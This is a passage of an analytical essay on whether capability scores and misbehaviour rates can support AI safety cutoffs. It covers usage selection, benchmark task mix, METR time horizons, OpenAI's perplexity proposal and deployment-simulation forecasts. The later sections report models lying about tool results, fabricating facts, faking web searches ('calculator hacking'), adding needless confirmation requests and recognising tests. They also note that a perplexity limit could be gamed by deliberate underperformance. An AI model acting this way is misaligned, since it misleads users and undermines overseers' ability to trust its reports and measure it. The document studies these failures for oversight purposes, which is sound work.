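People tend to use more capable models for harder tasks. Among Claude.ai's paying users, Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 55 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that a task would pay in the US, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points, and by 2.8 points on the API. If Opus misbehaved more often than a cheaper model, the harder tasks might fully explain the difference, as in the earlier Simpson's paradox example. Anthropic measured these choices at one date, so they show how people divide tasks among the available models, but are weaker evidence that a new release leads people to try tasks nobody would have tried before.

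Between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was monitoring markets and proposing investments. By February, a risk analysis based on the November mix of uses would have given both too little weight, and an error in an automated trade can cost far more than one in a draft email.

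Prices and usage limits push in the other direction. Opus costs more per token (a small chunk of text) than Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic suggests that some people save it for difficult work to avoid hitting their limits. Students may be especially careful with theirs. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not tested it by changing a price and watching what users do.

Safeguards can also change how people use AI systems. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, and many users turn this off as they gain experience. If a safeguard refuses some requests, the people who make them might switch to a competitor's model. The first company's misbehaviour rate would then fall, even if those people did the same things with the other model.

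An analyst who derives a capability threshold from a risk limit can't treat use as fixed, because releasing the model changes it. Last year's mix of uses is a reasonable starting point only if the new model is not much better at anything people want it to do.

### People bring tasks they expect to succeed

Users also choose what to ask based partly on what they think will work, so success rates in real use depend on their judgement as well as the model's ability.

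In the January edition, Anthropic compared success with task length, the time a person would need to do the task alone. Claude estimated both from the transcripts. On the API, success fell from around 60 per cent for tasks of less than an hour to about 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly with length. Extrapolating that line gives 50 per cent at about 19 hours.

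METR's time horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but METR tests every model on a fixed set of tasks. This horizon was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was available when Anthropic took its sample, and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out afterwards. Part of the difference between 2 and 19 hours may come from how people use chat, where they break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way. Part of it probably comes from selection, because people may not give Claude long tasks they expect it to fail, so those failures don't appear in the logs.

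Users' choice of which tasks to give a model can also hide progress. Suppose a model could complete 40 of 100 possible tasks, and users recognise 30 of the 60 it would fail and don't submit them. The logs then contain 70 tasks and show a success rate of 57 per cent. A better model can complete 55 of the 100. Users now trust it more and hold back only 5 of the 45 it would fail, so the logs contain 95 tasks and show a success rate of 58 per cent. The share of possible tasks the model can complete has risen by 15 percentage points, but the measured success rate has risen by only about one. Anthropic similarly warns that better models might not improve its figures, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks.

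It matters which of these numbers a cutoff is meant to limit. The rate in the logs is suitable for estimating how often things go wrong with current users, but it is a poor estimate of what the model could do for someone who tries everything, such as an attacker with plenty of time.

### METR's experiment with software developers

Selection can bias even randomised experiments, which are the usual remedy for it. METR ran such an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. Each programmer listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first round, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer).

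METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because AI had by then become too useful for many developers to give up.

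Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, the estimated benefit is too small. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers.

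Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the randomisation, because the completed tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was hard to measure how long a task took. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made selection worse, although its interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

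METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or having researchers choose the tasks again. If researchers chose the tasks, developers could not withhold the ones where AI helps most, but the results would describe the researchers' tasks rather than the developers' own. METR also considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would reduce the selective withholding of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

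### What the logs leave out

The usage data have gaps, some of which affect the uses that safety cutoffs are meant to catch. The companies hold the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check a classification against the original conversation. Each study covers a single company, so someone who moves to a competitor disappears from the data.

Business use is only partly visible. The ChatGPT study excludes business plans. Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its API data cover traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Most of the API records in the Economic Index are from businesses, but each contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Anthropic cannot reliably link these records into sessions, so an agent that does something harmful through a series of innocent-looking steps would be hard to spot.

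Rare uses are also hard to see. To protect privacy, Anthropic groups similar requests and reports a group only if it contains at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a use that makes up less than 0.05 per cent of them therefore doesn't appear as a separate group. For its comparison of countries, Anthropic also removed conversations flagged as possible safety violations. Both choices are sensible for a study of the economy, but they remove much of the information needed to estimate the risk of biological misuse, for example.

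Since models assign the categories, classification errors can look like changes in use. Anthropic checked its new classifiers for Claude.ai against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that their results are directionally accurate. In the agent study, Claude sometimes wrongly detected a human overseer, so the true share of actions with human involvement may be below 73 per cent. Two chapters of Anthropic's January edition also give different figures for computer and mathematical tasks, 46 and 52 per cent of API use, perhaps because they counted different sets of records.

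Comparisons between editions are even riskier. If all seven days had equal traffic, the June weekday and weekend figures would put personal use at about 39 per cent, down from 42 per cent in February. But the June edition adds Cowork conversations to chat and changes how Anthropic samples and processes the data. The three-point fall could be a real change in how people use Claude, or it could come entirely from the changes to the data and method.

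## Do capability scores keep their meaning when the tasks change?

Capability scores come from a fixed list of tasks, so they don't change when customers use AI for different tasks, but they can change when test designers revise the list. The effect of a revision depends on how the score combines its tasks. A plain benchmark average combines them very differently from METR's time horizon, an index of many benchmarks, or perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 as a basis for industry-wide limits.

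### Benchmark averages

Most benchmark scores are simply the percentage of correct answers, so a subject's weight is its share of the questions.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pools 54 benchmarks, with about 839,000 questions in ten languages, into a collection called BenchHub to measure how much the mix of questions matters. A small language model labelled each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. Of the English questions, 65 per cent fell outside the subjects their benchmarks advertised. More than half the questions in the English version of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, are on humanities and social science, while 76 per cent of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean test may be weak at Korean or weak at science, and comparing the two averages doesn't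 show which.

The researchers then tested 15 open-weight models on sets of 1,000 questions. In 100 simulations, they drew the questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, and in the subject proportions of two existing benchmarks, MixEval and Chatbot Arena.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Average range of a model's score across the four schemes | 3.39 points | 4.95 points |
| Largest range for any model | 4.95 points | 7.25 points |
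| Comparisons of two schemes in which a model's ranks differed significantly | 53.3% | 54.4% |

A model that gets 60 per cent right on 1,000 random questions has a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling. The effect of the task mix is therefore about as large as the noise in a single test. Adding more questions reduces the noise but not the effect of the mix.

Models with similar average scores can also have different strengths. Among pairs of models whose overall English scores were within 5 points, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points when the researchers compared subject by subject. In nearly 30 per cent of all pairs, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in the art and sports category. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, the best model on the general test came second. All of these were fairly small open-weight models, and the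 model used to label the subjects was right only 87 per cent of the time, so the exact figures may not apply to the models that company cutoffs are meant for.

The mix of questions matters only when a model does better at some of them than at others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, developed a measure of this called HARMONY. They sort a benchmark's questions into subdomains according to how similarly a model responds to them. For subdomain i with share wᵢ and score sᵢ, and an overall score μ, they calculate

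pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where b sets how quickly a subdomain loses weight as its score departs from the average, and the pᵢ sum to one. HARMONY is the entropy of the pᵢ, which is high when they are evenly spread, divided by its maximum. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value is a warning that the average may describe only part of the test.

HARMONY varied widely across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. When the researchers removed questions that were too similar to others, leaving a more even mix, scores on high-HARMONY benchmarks hardly changed. Scores on low-HARMONY benchmarks, including the medical research test PubMedQA, shifted by statistically significant amounts. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, because the researchers removed up to half of the questions from the benchmarks with the lowest HARMONY and as few as 5 per cent from those with the highest.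 They also checked how sensitive the results were to the removal rate.

HARMONY can be low even when a model does equally well in every subdomain, because the formula also depends on the subdomains' sizes. Suppose a model scores exactly 82 per cent in each of three subdomains, one of which makes up 80 per cent of the test and the others 10 per cent each. Its average would stay at 82 per cent however the mix of subdomains changed, yet its HARMONY is only 0.58. A low value is a reason to look at the separate scores, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend, but it doesn't prove that the average is misleading.

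In their results, HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily as two versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained on more text, while average accuracy barely changed. The models' strengths were spreading to new parts of the tests, but someone tracking only average accuracy would have seen little change.

### The same questions, run differently

Even if the questions stay the same, a model's score depends on how evaluators pose them and mark the answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI's Astra crossed the Critical cutoff. They ran ten models and found 15 recurring ways the procedure could change a score even when the model stayed the same.

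In the worst cases, the software was broken for one model. One benchmark stopped reading each answer at the first line break, when Qwen3.6 had only started its reasoning, so it recorded an empty answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. A company testing its own model would probably notice such a failure. Ordinary scoring and prompting choices have smaller effects that are easier to miss. Changing the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text shifted the affected models' scores by a median of 1.3 points, and changing the prompting mode shifted them by a median of 7 points.

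When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks under one standard procedure, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. A developer could therefore push a model over a cutoff, or back under it, by updating its test software, even if the model and the questions stayed the same. The audit also found that more than 95 per cent of the questions in four of the eight benchmarks tested knowledge rather than analysis, which makes those benchmarks an odd basis for a cutoff on a model's ability to break into computer systems.

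### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the percentage of correct answers with a length of time. METR gives a model tasks that skilled people have also done, or whose length it has estimated, and records whether the model succeeds. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

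where t is the time a person would need, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives tasks from large families of similar ones less weight, so that one family does not dominate the fit.

The horizon has an advantage over a percentage because its unit doesn't depend on how many easy questions the test contains. If METR adds more ten-minute tasks of the same kind, the model should succeed on most of them, as the curve predicts, and h should barely move. But this works only if length is a good guide to difficulty, and two kinds of task that take people equally long may differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

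*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) found that time horizons for computer use, in which a model works through a screen by clicking and typing, were about 50 times shorter than those for software tasks. A pooled horizon therefore depends heavily on how many tasks come from each field. If a hypothetical model had a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, its pooled horizon would fall as the share of computer-use tasks rose.

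| Share of computer-use tasks at every length | Length at which half of all attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 minutes |
| 20% | 62 minutes |
| 50% | 14 minutes |
| 100% | 2 minutes |

With equal shares, the result is the geometric mean of the two horizons, √(100 × 2), or about 14 minutes. If computer-use tasks make up a fifth of the mix, the pooled figure falls by 38 per cent, although the model is as good in each field as before. METR's headline series mostly covers software tasks, which makes it more consistent over time but means it gives little information about what a model can do in other fields.

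In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reviewed the choices behind METR's own figures. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. The model may have seen public tasks or their solutions in training. Alternatively, the private tasks may be harder for their length, in which case the drop would come from the change in the mix of tasks. Either way, a 40 per cent drop would take a model from 12 hours, roughly METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, to about 7, which would move it from above a 10-hour cutoff to below it.

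METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a 40 per cent reduction in the horizon equals about two months of progress. That discrepancy is tolerable for someone tracking how fast AI is improving, but more serious for a company deciding whether to release a particular model.

The measure also has a ceiling, because METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. By May 2026 it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs the model to fail some long tasks, and the suite contains too few tasks that long. METR can still tell that a strong model has passed a cutoff of 8 hours, but not whether it has passed one of 40. Adding longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but METR would then have to run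 older models on the new suite to find out whether an hour on it means the same as an hour on the old one.

### Indices that join many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement. Its Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to make up for this by placing models on a common scale even when they have been tested on different benchmarks. Few benchmarks are useful for both GPT-4 and the newest models, because the old ones are too easy for the newest models and the new ones are too hard for GPT-4. Models released in between have been tested on some of both, so their scores link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

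The index rests on a latent-ability model, which psychologists use for exams in which students answer different questions. It assumes that each AI model m has one underlying ability Cₘ, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (Cₘ − D_b)))

Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model that scores 50 per cent on a benchmark has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. The selection of benchmarks indirectly sets the task weights. A field with ten benchmarks has more influence than a field with one, and a score close to 0 or 100 per cent gives little information about a model's exact ability. Every new benchmark also changes the fit, so the values for old models can change slightly between editions.

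The crucial assumption, that one number is enough to describe a model, has some support. When Berriche and colleagues analysed ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, a single component accounted for 95.25 per cent of the variation in scores. But their models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and the strong ones beat the weak ones at almost everything. Differences between fields matter more among models of similar strength, as the BenchHub pairs showed. Even the cybersecurity data included two pairs of nearly identical tasks where the models ranked quite differently from one task to the other, largely because the marking rules differed.

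A single ability score fails most clearly when a model is strong in only one field. For example, a company might use four benchmarks, each with difficulty 0 and slope 1, one of them in cybersecurity. A new model with an ability of 0 in the three general fields and 3 in cybersecurity would score 50 per cent on each general benchmark and 95 per cent on the cybersecurity one. Its average would be 61 per cent, which gives a best-fitting single ability of 0.46. The formula would then predict a cybersecurity score of 61 per cent, far below the actual 95 per cent. If the company's cutoff were an ability of 1, the model would fall well below it.

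Now suppose three of the four benchmarks had been in cybersecurity. The average would be 84 per cent, the estimated ability would be 1.65, and the same model would be over the cutoff. A simple average has the same problem, but it is harder to see with an ability estimate because the estimate looks like a property of the model.

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index that relies on the same assumption. This matters because the company's policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates research. A model that improved mainly at AI research might barely score higher on a general index, particularly if most of the benchmarks tested something else. The index would be more useful for detecting a general speedup in model progress, which should appear in most fields at once.

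### Perplexity

Before a company teaches a model to hold conversations or use tools, it trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code. This stage is called pretraining, and its product is a base model. Log-perplexity measures how well the base model predicts material it has not seen. If the model gave probability qₜ to the token that actually came next at position t, then over T tokens

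L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln qₜ

and perplexity itself is e^L. Lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models on this measure and use it to set shared safety standards. In his view, pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence, and later methods mainly harness it. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning).

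Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which competitors normally keep from one another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what the company associates with each level. The perplexities in the middle column assume natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
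| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on long-standing questions |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The measurements extend to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as evidence that pretraining is still improving. OpenAI says the curve steepened sharply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly because AI did some of the work.

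### An average over somebody's code

Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so it depends on the text chosen, just as a benchmark score depends on the questions chosen. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If an analyst sorts the tokens into kinds, where kind k has share wₖ of the tokens and average loss Lₖ, then the log-perplexity is L = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ, which has the same form as an aggregate misbehaviour rate.

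Suppose 90 per cent of the tokens in such a snapshot are routine, such as brackets and repeated names, with an average loss of 0.5. The other 10 per cent are places where the programmer had to make a real decision, with an average loss of 3.5. The overall average loss is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. If decisions made up 12 per cent of another snapshot, the same model would score 0.86. That 0.06 change equals the distance from 0.76, where the mathematics results appeared, to the top of the window that worries Pachocki. A given reduction in the overall loss also counts the same whether it comes from routine tokens or from decisions, although a reduction from decisions is probably better evidence of what the model can do.

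Mint's *Explained* repeats four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. The first is that developers use different evaluation texts and training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained on a broader mix.

He also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model that picks the right token between two options nine times out of ten, but always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, has a log-perplexity of 0.55. Another model that is right eight times out of ten, giving its choice a probability of 0.95 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, has a log-perplexity of 0.22. The second model makes twice as many mistakes but scores much better because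 it is more confident when it is right.

Pachocki's third concession, and the most damaging for a cutoff, is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, and a limit on perplexity would have detected almost none of this progress.

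The last weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable for any model. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same drop removes 55 per cent. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger jumps in ability, so equal drops in loss don't represent equal increases in risk.

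The location of the window is also uncertain. Pachocki extrapolates it from recent progress and concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematics results appeared at a loss of about 0.76 but doubts that this shows the lower loss caused them, since many other things were improving at the same time. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The window could still be right, but it is a forecast based on one company's models and one body of code.

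### Tokens of different sizes

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that developers split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A limit on raw perplexity per token would therefore make an Anthropic model look closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI model.

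Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If the first splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second is already past Pachocki's window. Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of bytes in the file, removes this difference. For a file of 4,000 bytes, both models score 800 / (4,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits per byte.

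Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard, and they are right about the mathematics. Manheim's remaining complaint, about fairness, is that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave their competitors to explain why it needs changing. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

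In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could stay within the limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting the chosen text, without losing much of the ability the developer cares about. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but he agrees that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be trivial. Keeping the dataset secret would make this harder, but then developers could not check one another's results. An independent body could hold the text and run the tests, though it would need access to the base models, which companies guard closely.

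Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on finished models would let developers keep improving their training methods, so they could cross the limit quickly if the agreement collapsed. He prefers caps on computing power or a mandatory delay before deployment. Manheim would first halt all training until developers had agreed on rules.

### Why a shared number might still help

A perplexity cutoff avoids a weakness of compute cutoffs, which allow more capable models as algorithms improve. It stays equally strict when pretraining improves, whether people or AI systems discovered the improvement. This is the main argument for Pachocki's proposal, and it is a good one if automated research accelerates progress, which he thinks could happen as early as 2027.

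A falling loss is also easy to interpret within one company. If the developer keeps its dataset and tokeniser fixed, it means that the company's base models are getting better at predicting that text. Mowshowitz argues that companies should publish their figures even if nobody can yet compare them, because the trend across each company's models is already informative. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around.

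Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a figure of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the figures are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, recommended bits per byte for future comparisons and acknowledged that access to a rival's test set was a special case. The exchange shows that competitors can measure base models on the same text if they choose to, though one example doesn't prove that an industry standard is workable.

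International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without a specified milestone, developers would know where to stop but not what would allow them to continue.

### Which scores could bear a cutoff?

A benchmark average can support a cutoff within one field if the developer fixes the questions, the software and the marking rules. With 1,000 questions and a score near 60 per cent, the cutoff needs a margin of about 3 points for sampling error. If the developer has to switch to a different mix of questions, the largest English shift in BenchHub suggests adding another 5 points. A company that wanted to act before a model reached 60 per cent would then start its review at 52 per cent. This 8-point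 margin is a rough minimum because BenchHub's models were small, and it doesn't cover the 7 points that a different prompting mode can add. The developer could instead run a few older models on both versions of the test and adjust the cutoff to match, which would take fewer resources.

A cutoff based on METR's time horizon needs a proportional margin. If a different selection of tasks can lower a result by 40 per cent, a company with a 10-hour cutoff should begin its review at 6 hours. This margin works only for software tasks and for horizons well below the 16-hour ceiling. Horizons can differ between fields by a factor of 50, which is too much for any reasonable margin to cover, so a company worried about computer use needs a separate horizon for it. A general index can similarly miss a specialised model's strength in one field, so a low value is no reason to skip the tests in cybersecurity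 or biology. The index could still be used to trigger a wider round of testing when progress speeds up.

A developer can remove the largest errors in perplexity by always using the same text and reporting bits per byte. But it can't choose a margin for what happens after pretraining, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed very little on this scale. A base model above the limit may still become dangerous once the developer has trained it to reason and given it tools. Perplexity is better suited to an early trigger, since the developer knows it before that later training begins. A limit of 0.70 bits per byte, for instance, could require the developer to start preparing tests and safeguards for the finished model.

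## Can tests before release predict how often a model will misbehave in use?

A cutoff on misbehaviour requires an estimate of how often a model will misbehave with real users, which a capability score doesn't provide because it measures what the model can do on a test. A company can measure that rate from its logs only after release. OpenAI has tried to forecast it by giving a new model conversations that people have already had with an older one. For common kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts are usually within a factor of two of the actual rate, but a few are far off. Failures too rare to appear in the sample need a different method.

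### How deployment simulation works

Many safety tests use prompts that researchers wrote, or chose because they had caused trouble before. These prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method that starts from ordinary use instead.

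1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and call this the prefix.
2. They discard what came next and have the new model write its own reply, in an imitation of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
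4. Another model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In the notation for aggregate rates, the forecast is

R̂ = Σₖ wₖ(old) × rₖ(new)

The method combines the new model's rate of misbehaviour on each kind of request with the mix of requests from the old deployment, and nobody has to define the kinds. It can therefore detect a change in the model's behaviour, but not a change in what people ask for.

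The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Grader errors also limit what the comparison in step 5 can prove. If a grader overlooks half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the later rate even though both are too low.

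The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The 20 categories range from disallowed content, such as harassment, to misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. Williams and colleagues left out business plans, API traffic, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore give little evidence about coding agents.

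Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that models rarely recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use and 5.1 per cent of those from simulated conversations. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should therefore distort the forecast less. OpenAI already includes estimates from production-like traffic in the system cards (published safety reports) for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

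### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the disallowed-content categories, they could compare it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7.

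Part of that gap comes from the extremism category, where the difficult prompts never produced an unsafe reply from any of the models. The existing test therefore showed no change each time, which counted as three wrong answers. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the existing test 7 times. A company also couldn't apply the 1.5-fold condition before release, because it depends on the outcome. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

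OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, where error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation reflects lasting differences between categories, since GPT-5.4 fabricates facts over 100 times as often as it mentions being tested. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, compared with about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used unchanged as the forecast.

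So the most demanding comparison is with a forecast of no change. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error if "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
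| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Sum of all 20 categories | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 | 1.2× | 1.2× |

The data did not support the researchers' registered hypothesis that their forecasts would beat "no change". They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours affect this kind of score most. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost cancels its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

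The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, and that the simulation has its own bias, which shows most when there is little change to detect. This defence is reasonable, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a rise in misbehaviour, whereas the simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly.

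The forecast looks more accurate for the sum of all the categories than for individual ones. This total counts a reply twice if it falls into two categories. The forecast total is only about 15 per cent below the real one because large errors in single categories either offset each other or hardly affect the total. But the forecast implied a rise of about 1 per cent from GPT-5.2, and the real rise was 20 per cent. A company with a cutoff of 1,300 on the total would have expected to stay below it but would have crossed it.

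The timing of the forecasts also affects how much weight they deserve. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. Later it corrected two errors in the baselines. The forecasts did not beat "no change" by a statistically significant margin at any stage, including the only one completed before release. They did beat an estimate from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because it made its last corrections after seeing the results.

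### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in simulated conversations before that release. It was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is limited evidence that an audit would catch the next new misalignment.

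Two releases later, the problem was already known, but the simulation still got its rate wrong. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, well below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 35.2, but a company that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Such an error could have two causes. People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the simulated service may have differed from the real one. To separate these, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

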